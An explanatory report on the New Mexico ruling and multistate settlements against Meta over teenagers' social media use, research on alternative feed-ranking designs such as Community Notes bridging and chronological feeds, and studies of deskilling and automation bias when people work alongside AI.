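Both sides at the trial produced evidence that many things affect teenagers' mental health, from genes to neighbourhoods. They disputed how much social media adds. In New Mexico, persistent sadness or hopelessness was 16% more common among high school students in 2023 than in 2013, and major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled over roughly the same period. Social media spread in those years, but so did other possible causes.

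Comparisons between teenagers are more informative. In 2023, New Mexico high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. This doesn't establish that social media caused the symptoms, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, or a violent home may lead to both heavy use and depression.

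Any estimate of the harm depends heavily on what explains the gap. Suppose that 400 of a school's 1,000 students use social media hourly and 136 of them have symptoms of depression, compared with 150 of the other 600. The rates are 34% and 25%, which gives the 36% gap. Social media accounts for 36 of the school's 286 cases, or about 13%, if it causes the whole gap, and for none if the gap exists only because depressed students use it more.

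Zachary Ward, an expert in decision science who testified for the state, estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health concern would have had none without social media. That came to one in ten of all children that age. These figures imply that nearly half of all children that age had some concern, so his definition was broad. Ward drew on well-designed medical studies and adjusted for other causes recorded in the state's 2023 survey, but that adjustment couldn't account for causes the survey didn't cover.

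The psychologist Jean Twenge testified that most studies that follow the same teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression. She added that in experiments, people who give it up or cut down become less lonely and depressed. The experiments are better evidence of cause, but one in which a few people leave Instagram can't show what would happen if a whole school did.

Three of Meta's experts, including the psychologist Laurence Steinberg, replied that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. A report by the US National Academies, which Meta submitted as evidence, reached a similar conclusion about the whole population. Biedscheid found the experts' approach too restrictive. He also remarked that none of the three regularly treats patients, which is a weak reason to discount them in an argument about population statistics.

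Scientists and judges can reasonably reach different answers because they apply different standards. A civil court decides whether the evidence as a whole makes it more likely than not that Meta contributed substantially, while a scientist may want much more before calling a cause established. Biedscheid also made the simpler argument that features which display popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety and make teenagers sleep less, whatever the exact percentages. The case for specific harms, such as late-night use and contact from predatory adults, is stronger than the case that social media explains most of the rise in distress.

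### What the judge ordered

The $567 million goes into a fund to address the harm, including $420 million for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme. Biedscheid cut it to five years, because a longer one would treat harms that do not yet exist, and reduced the amount further to account for other companies' role in the problem. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to PBS's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, so the fund equals about one day's revenue.

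The restrictions on the apps may therefore matter more. For accounts that Meta knows or estimates to belong to under-18s in New Mexico, it must:

- limit use to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram
- stop push notifications from 10pm to 7am, and from 8am to 3pm on school days, except for urgent alerts and messages from people the user is connected to
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them.

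The cap of 90 hours a month allows about three hours a day. According to Meta's data, the heaviest 1% of teenage Facebook users in New Mexico spend at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook, or about 145 hours a month, so the cap would cut their time by at least 38%. It would not affect somebody who spends two hours a day on the apps. It also would not change what the ranking system optimises for during the 90 hours.

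### Why he left the algorithms alone

Judge Biedscheid agreed with New Mexico that autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations combine with like counts to encourage compulsive use. The US Surgeon General had recommended in 2026 that companies eliminate such features. Biedscheid nevertheless refused to order changes to autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations, for reasons that also apply outside New Mexico.

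He objected that the state's requests about algorithms were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and that granting them would be like putting the factory into receivership. A court can enforce a 90-hour cap because anyone with Meta's logs can check it. An order to rank posts for teenagers' wellbeing is much harder to enforce because wellbeing is hard to measure, which is also why engineers find it harder to optimise than clicks. But the state could make precise requests about ranking. In 2021 Facebook removed predicted comments and shares from its ranking of political posts, and a court could describe and check the same change for teenagers' feeds.

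Biedscheid would still have had legal objections to such a request. Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the First Amendment protects free speech. Autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations determine how people see other users' posts, so he thought restricting them would risk violating both. He considered notifications and like counts less closely tied to content. A notification often reaches someone who isn't using the app, and hiding the number of likes leaves the post unchanged.

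Section 230 therefore limits the remedy but not liability, so Meta has to pay for harm that its algorithms helped to cause but may keep running them. Biedscheid had already ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from the nuisance claim, because the state was challenging the design of the platforms rather than particular posts.

His other objection was that restricting Meta alone could unreasonably damage its business, because its rivals use the same features and were not in court. Similarly, he predicted that strict age checks would send users to other platforms.

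Biedscheid did bar Meta from recommending a teenager's account to an adult with no connection to that teenager. This rule is far easier to define and check than a new goal for the whole system because it prohibits a particular result.

Enforcement depends heavily on Meta. The judge rejected the state's request for an independent monitor because the state had not defined what the monitor would measure, so Meta will report on its own compliance twice a year. Meta could also meet some of the requirements without doing much good. For example, it must improve its rate of detecting new child abuse images by at least 5% in five years, but it reports the baseline itself, and a low baseline would make the target easier to meet.

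The limits also do not reach teenagers whom Meta mistakes for adults. Federal privacy law restricts the data that companies can collect about children under 13, including data that would help software recognise them. Biedscheid adopted Meta's proposals for checking ages but called them "far from ideal or sufficient".

### The Los Angeles verdict and the deal with the states

New Mexico was one of several places where Meta faced trial in 2026. On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent for designing platforms that harm young people (Novak Jones and Raymond, *YouTube, Snap and TikTok settle school district's social media addiction claims*, 2026). It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta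 appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The award is tiny for companies of this size, but many other claims are pending. The Next Web's *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget* calculates that if 1,300 school districts each received $27 million, the total would be $35 billion. Jury selection in another case, against Meta and Snap, began in October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

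In the largest case, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland on 18 August. Eight days later, the company settled with them and dozens of other state and territorial governments without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement the same day, and it gave Meta six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

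Reported totals for Meta's settlements differ mainly because some include Texas. The main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta (2026) includes Texas in its figure of about $18 billion. PPC Land puts the maximum under the main agreement's exhibits at $17.2 billion. Only $12.19 billion of the main agreement is certain, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), and Meta has ten years to pay it, which averages about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of its 2025 revenue.

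New Mexico and Florida are the only states outside the two agreements. The settlement restricts teenagers' use more tightly than Biedscheid's order does, although parents can lift its limits. The terms below come from Meta's announcement and *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026).

| For users under 18 | New Mexico order | Settlement | Settlement if rivals join |
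|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 90 hours a month on both apps together | 2 hours a day on both apps together | 1 hour a day on each app |
| Night | No notifications, 10pm–7am | No notifications, 10pm–7am; most of each app blocked, midnight–6am | Most of each app blocked, 10pm–7am |
| Personalised feed | No change | Users can choose a feed without personalisation | Same |
| Autoplay | No change | Users can turn it off | Same |
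| Who checks | Meta reports to the court and the state | An independent auditor | Same |
| Duration | 5 years | Mostly 10 years, but 5 for the time limit and night block | 10 years |

The settlement goes further on ranking than the New Mexico order, because teenagers will be able to choose a feed that doesn't use Meta's recommendation system. They have to ask for it unless a parent makes it the default, and many may not ask, just as many YouTube users don't know about the "Not interested" button. Infinite scroll stays, as Jennifer King of Stanford University points out in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). Meta can also go on ranking by engagement for everyone who keeps the personalised feed.

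The auditor will have access to Meta's data, systems and staff. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, expects that the states will have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents will be unlikely to see the data.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in both trials, wants the company to be required to show that young people are experiencing less harm, as measured by someone outside the company. The settlement mostly requires particular features and response times. For example, Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours, but it could meet that target with quick replies that help nobody. Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the deal, according to the Daily Journal, but she worried about ways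 around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them.

### Paying to bind competitors

Meta will owe the remaining sum of about $5 billion only if its rivals accept similar restrictions. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) names the rivals as Snap, TikTok and YouTube, and adds that the larger platforms must also agree to comparable payments. Meta puts the conditional sum at about $5.3 billion, including Texas. Half depends on YouTube paying the same amount and half on TikTok doing so. Rivals can become bound by settling with the states, coming under a law with equivalent rules, or complying voluntarily and verifiably.

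The term is meant to solve a coordination problem. Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and three on TikTok. If Instagram alone imposes a two-hour limit, the teenager may spend the lost hour on TikTok. Meta then loses a third of its time with the teenager to TikTok, and the teenager's total stays at six hours. If both apps impose the limit, the total falls to four hours and neither company gains on the other. Like the managers in Stein's model of quarterly earnings, each company might accept restraint if the others did, but loses by going first.

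Meta itself makes this argument, saying that when one app restricts teenagers "they simply move to another". Meta has an interest in saying so, and it is uncertain how strong the effect is, since some teenagers might go to sleep instead. But the fear of losing users can deter a company from acting even if it is unfounded. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now campaigns for child safety online, agrees that the industry needs a common standard and asks why it took a court case to get Meta to say so.

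The arrangement gives the states a strong reason to pursue Meta's rivals. If YouTube and TikTok both agreed, the states would collect about $5.3 billion from each of the three companies, or $16 billion in all. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) calls this a "bounty" for imposing specific rules on competitors, and Keller has found no precedent for it. TikTok has since made a similar deal with Alabama, which received $116.2 million at once and will get another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with the company.

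One danger is that the money rewards states for getting rivals to accept Meta's terms, when other terms might protect children better. For example, compared with a two-hour limit on Instagram and Facebook combined, a one-hour limit on each halves the time allowed for a teenager who uses only Instagram but changes nothing for one who already splits two hours evenly between them.

Rivals also have good reasons not to join. Joining would cost YouTube or TikTok billions of dollars and reduce the time teenagers spend on them, while staying out lets them take in users whom Meta turns away. The main reason to join is protection from lawsuits by the states. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the conditions would ever be met, and in late November researchers were still saying that the deal would work only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat joined (Spangler (2026), in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to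 sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*). Even full agreement could break down. If a new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers for at least half an hour a day for four consecutive months, the industry may no longer count as having adopted the rules.

### Laws that cover every platform

A legislature can bind all the competitors at once, which is why Biedscheid thought rules on autoplay and infinite scroll should come from lawmakers or government agencies. The European Union already has such a law, the Digital Services Act. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year the risks their services create, including risks to children and to mental wellbeing, and to reduce them. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual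 revenue. For Meta in 2025, that would have been about $12 billion, nearly as much as the main US settlement guarantees over ten years.

In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It cited infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations, including the three features that Biedscheid had felt unable to address. TikTok rejected the finding.

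The European approach partly avoids the problem of vague requests, because the company has to identify the risks of its own design and justify its response. The regulator doesn't need to write a better ranking formula. But because the company writes the assessment, it may define the risks in ways that suit it. Enforcement is also slow. The Commission reached its preliminary finding on TikTok two years after opening the case.

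US states have tried to regulate feeds more directly. A 2024 California law prohibits platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and New York passed a similar law that year. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged California's law on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the rule on feeds as a whole, but blocked a requirement to hide like counts by default because that requirement singled out particular content. Biedscheid later reached almost the opposite conclusion, treating like counts as safe to regulate and feeds as too close to speech.

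### Is a ranking a form of speech?

The free-speech objection is that choosing and ordering posts resembles newspaper editing. A government that can tell Meta not to favour one kind of post for teenagers might later tell it to favour pro-government posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts according to its own standards as protected expression. But it expressly left open whether the same applies to feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users behave online.

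That question matters a great deal for engagement ranking, because a system that promotes whatever a teenager will probably click on may express no view, unlike an editor who judges a story and leaves it out. On most feeds, companies remove or demote some posts under their own rules and rank the rest largely by predicted behaviour. A court would have to decide whether the state can regulate one without the other.

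Users also have rights, and a two-hour limit stops a teenager from reading about an election as well as from watching make-up videos. The settlement exempts direct messages and lets parents lift the limit, but a parent who dislikes what a child reads can refuse to lift it. Some critics argue that the states won concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Meta's consent avoided a constitutional test of the terms, so the settlement doesn't establish that a state could impose them on a company that refused.

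Platforms can't easily defend the same feature both as their own speech and under Section 230. In 2024 another federal appeals court ruled in the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a video of a "Blackout Challenge" to her. It held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, and that Section 230 gave no immunity from some of the claims because it covers only what other people say. On that reasoning, a company that defends its ranking as its own speech becomes more exposed to lawsuits over what the ranking recommends.

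## Ranking systems designed for other goals

Judge Biedscheid did not order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because New Mexico had not said precisely what they should maximise instead of engagement. Researchers have suggested ranking posts by what users say they value, by whether opposed groups both approve of them, or by when they were posted. They have also suggested letting users choose between ranking systems built by third parties. Since 2020, researchers have tested several of these ideas on real users.

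### What users say they value

In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues then asked the users about each tweet, in random order.

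Tweets selected by the engagement ranking expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers also felt worse about their opponents afterwards (by 0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, readers rated the engagement selection only slightly higher overall (by 0.06) and rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's tests had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site.

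The researchers then simulated a third feed of the ten tweets each user had rated highest out of the twenty or so collected. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on opponents were about as common as in the engagement feed. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards opponents, but reducing that hostility was their own goal rather than one the users had stated. The simulation also had very few tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them.

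A later study suggests that some kinds of engagement are much worse proxies than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values (−0.15). Likes and reposts fitted users' values fairly well, but replies didn't, probably because people reply to posts that annoy them. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

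This suggests a simple correction, giving replies less weight. But the explanation still needs a direct test, because only about 65 of the 961 likes, reposts and replies that the researchers recorded were replies.

Users' stated preferences are also a proxy. People may ask for the feed they think they ought to want, and a platform has to predict most of their answers, as YouTube does. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement.

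### Bridging and Community Notes

Bridging means ranking content by whether it gets approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Its best-known use is Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers write for misleading posts on X. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the software uses the ratings to select which notes everyone sees.

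When Twitter began testing the system in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". One political camp could therefore get its favourite notes published if it supplied most of the raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, and is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without data on raters' politics, and places people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways at opposite ends of a scale. A note appears if its helpfulness, i_n, is at least 0.40 and it passes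 some further checks.

Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally generous (i_u = 0), and μ is 0.2. The larger camp loves note A, while both camps moderately like note B.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the larger camp | 90 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the smaller camp | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| "Helpful" ratings overall | 91% | 70% |
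| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Shown under the old 84% rule? | Yes | No |
| Shown under the 0.40 rule? | No | Yes |

Note A's average rating is 1.0 in one camp and 0.1 in the other. After subtracting μ, fitting these averages requires i_n + f_n = 0.8 and i_n − f_n = −0.1, so i_n = 0.35. The model attributes the rest of A's popularity to its viewpoint, however many raters the larger camp has.

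The real software also penalises large estimates, because most notes have few ratings, so a high score may be luck. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoint, so the software explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before turning to helpfulness. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the helpfulness penalty is like starting every note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. If note B's raters came equally from both camps, its score would be 0.35 after 20 ratings, and it would need about 36 ratings to appear.

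Twitter's researchers tested the new method by showing people misleading tweets with and without notes. In a December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the new method made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old rule. The 41% is probably an overestimate, because Twitter used that survey to select the method. In a new survey the following April, the figure was 26%. The new method also improved Republicans' ratings of the notes by about ten percentage points and Democrats' by about three.

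### Late notes and hostile raters

Studies cited by Laprevotte found that notes reduce resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. But X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By the time a note appears, the post has typically had about 80% of its engagement, so a note that halves the remaining resharing prevents only about a tenth of the total.

Volunteers have been able to use AI to write notes since July 2025, so the system is now short of ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. About a third would pass if they kept receiving ratings like those they already had, but many never get any more. He proposes publishing a note once it has at least as much support, on eight measures, as several notes X has already published. When he applied this rule to ten months of X's past data, it added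 35,945 notes. A separate sample of raters judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published.

Publishing notes on less evidence could make the system easier to manipulate, although Laprevotte's rule includes a safeguard against a single hostile rating. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's public code on 20,000 simulated notes and 10,750 simulated raters. Even when all the raters were honest, the system hid more than 40% of the helpful notes. When about 12% of raters always marked down helpful notes, it hid them all. X's software removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but at 12% the saboteurs had shifted the consensus. Real saboteurs may be less consistent, and X could change its defences in response, but the simulation shows that saboteurs wouldn't need to be close to a majority.

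Bridging can also bury accurate notes. Note A in the example might be true and well sourced, but the smaller camp might reject it because it is embarrassing. The model can also give too little weight to a minority's views because it has only one scale of viewpoints. If a note matters greatly to a small religious group but not to either main political camp, the group's approval has little effect on the score.

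Bridging may also reward vague statements that each side can read in its own way. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four datasets from Pol.is, an online tool for public consultation. It scored each statement by its approval in whichever of two opposed groups liked it less, and found no significant link between vagueness and a high score. This is reassuring for statements written for a consultation, but people might write differently if they knew that bridging determined who saw their statements.

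### Feeds in time order

Showing the newest posts first requires no prediction of what anyone will like, but it rewards frequent posting. If someone follows 50 friends who each post once a day and one page that posts 50 times a day, the page fills half the feed.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a time-ordered feed. These users spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook, they saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on their political attitudes or participation.

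Other experiments from that election also changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their opinions. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 users that reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that showing people about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation had no measurable effect on many outcomes.

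However, switching off an algorithm may not undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the time-ordered feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the time-ordered feed to the algorithmic one became more active (by 0.14 standard deviations) and gave more priority to conservative policy issues (by 0.11), but those who switched the other way showed no comparable change in their views.

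The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in the time-ordered feed. Participants in the 2020 experiments had already used ranked feeds, so those experiments can't show that algorithms have no political effect. But neither switch on X significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party, so the X results don't support the claim that engagement ranking makes Americans hate each other.

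### Reordering feeds from outside

The evidence that ranking affects such hostility comes from experiments that target particular kinds of post. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment on X without the platform's cooperation, using a browser extension that intercepted the feed. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. For a week in summer 2024, the extension moved flagged posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

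Of the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than a separate control group. The first estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, but the two results point in opposite directions, as expected, which gives the finding some support. The 2024 draft found no significant change in engagement. According to ScienceBlog, the published version reports that people with fewer flagged posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts.

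For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants, some of whom kept their normal feeds for comparison.

| Change to the feed | Hostility between parties (standard deviations) | Time on X |
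|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | No significant change | Rose |
| Raise constructive posts and lower hostile ones | −0.042 | Rose |
| Replace political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | No significant change | Rose |
| Replace political posts with ones that both parties should find valuable | No significant change | Fell |
| Add news from credible, politically varied outlets | −0.044 | Rose |

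Across all five methods, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100, which would reverse roughly two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

The study had ten main outcomes, and if none of the methods worked, ten independent tests would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. But all five methods moved hostility in the same direction, and the effect was similar in size to Piccardi's, so it is probably real, though small. It might be larger if a platform made the change for everyone, since the extension didn't work on phones and gave publishers and politicians no reason to change what they posted.

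The fourth method is the closest to Community Notes, but it relied on a language model's predictions of what average Republicans and Democrats would value. It had no significant effect on hostility by itself and was the only one to reduce time on X. Bridging may therefore work better for choosing corrections than for choosing what people read, although using real approval from both sides might work better than using a model's predictions.

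Users' experience also became slightly worse overall (by 0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. A feed that makes people less hostile may be less pleasant to read, so a platform that ranked by satisfaction alone might reject it.

### Letting users choose

If people disagree about what a feed should maximise, one answer is to let each user choose. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that reorders feeds according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a similar system for X and reports an experiment on whether people could tell its feeds from X's own.

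Outside rankers of this kind have practical limits. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge received only the top 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected, so an outsider mostly reorders the platform's choices. A ranker also has to read its users' feeds, which is a privacy risk, and running a language model on every post costs money. If a ranking company paid for this with advertising, it would have the same reason as the platforms to maximise engagement.

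Many people may also never choose a feed themselves. X offers both an algorithmic and a time-ordered feed. The algorithmic one is the default, and 76% of participants were using it when they joined Gauthier's study. Some no doubt preferred it, but the figure suggests that whoever sets the default will still decide what most people see.

### What platforms have adopted

Community notes are the most widely adopted form of bridging. Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025, and YouTube and TikTok have tested similar features. X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can audit its decisions, but Truong and colleagues report that Meta and TikTok give researchers no such access. Meta publishes only about 6% of proposed notes. According to Laprevotte, Meta has concluded that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to be extended to more countries.

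Notes below posts are a cheap reform because volunteers write and rate them, in some cases replacing professional fact-checkers. A platform can also add them without changing what its feed maximises. Changing the feed could cost advertising revenue, and US courts may be unable to order it.

So far, researchers rather than platforms have driven most tests of new feeds. Meta did accept less activity from the volunteers in the 2020 experiments, but only temporarily. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, average use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues argue from this that better feeds need not conflict with the platforms' business. That is plausible for X, but Facebook would be giving up some of its users' time for a social benefit it can't sell to advertisers, as it did when it demoted political posts.

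## Why organisations lose the ability to correct a system

Some of the alternative feeds did better than engagement ranking in trials. But an organisation can adopt a better system only if somebody can see what is wrong with the current one and can replace it. At Wells Fargo and in Australia's welfare agency, staff saw the fault and managers ignored them. Organisations can also lose the ability to notice or fix a fault even when nobody suppresses warnings. Staff may forget how to do the work themselves, or approve whatever the software recommends. They may come to treat the measure as the goal, or grow used to small failures. Meanwhile, returning to the earlier way of working becomes more expensive. Experiments show clearly that people over-trust automated advice. The evidence on fading skills is mixed, and the other explanations rest mainly on case studies and argument.

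### Fading skills

Automation usually leaves people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that it also makes them worse at both. An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long time only watching the controls, the experienced operator may be a novice again. Yet people usually take over because something has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal running.

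Operators of an automated plant also lose knowledge of it, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Watching the plant doesn't replace running it, and even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display that shows little activity. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

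Bainbridge's argument draws on other people's studies, and a later test on pilots supports part of it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised it. They had more trouble recognising failed instruments and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. If that holds elsewhere, people may lose the ability to notice a fault before the ability to deal with it.

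The most discussed recent evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. They switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, worked both with and without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

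The study's design can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme during the study, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that a heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, which might partly reflect unusually good results beforehand. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

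In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The Norwegian figures below count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes are comparable with Poland's.

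| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, but using it on other days | 22.4% | – | – |
| After AI was removed | – | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the AI. Among experienced doctors, the data are compatible with effects from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study found a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. A lasting loss of that size therefore looks unlikely in Norway. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on it, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

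AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later examinations, although the study included only six doctors. Together, these studies give reason to worry about how people work when they can rely on AI, but they are weak evidence of permanent loss of skill.

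### Review that turns into approval

Many organisations have a person make the final decision so that someone can catch the software's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, weakens this protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%.

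The researchers planted far more errors than a working system makes, and no patient's health was at stake, so the drop in a real clinic could be much smaller. But the experiment shows that long experience isn't enough protection.

A reviewer can also take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sánchez describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers and a set of cancers that an AI had failed to flag. The readers typically found 71% of these cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the AI. This kind of mistake is especially hard to correct because nothing on the screen gives the reviewer a reason to look again.

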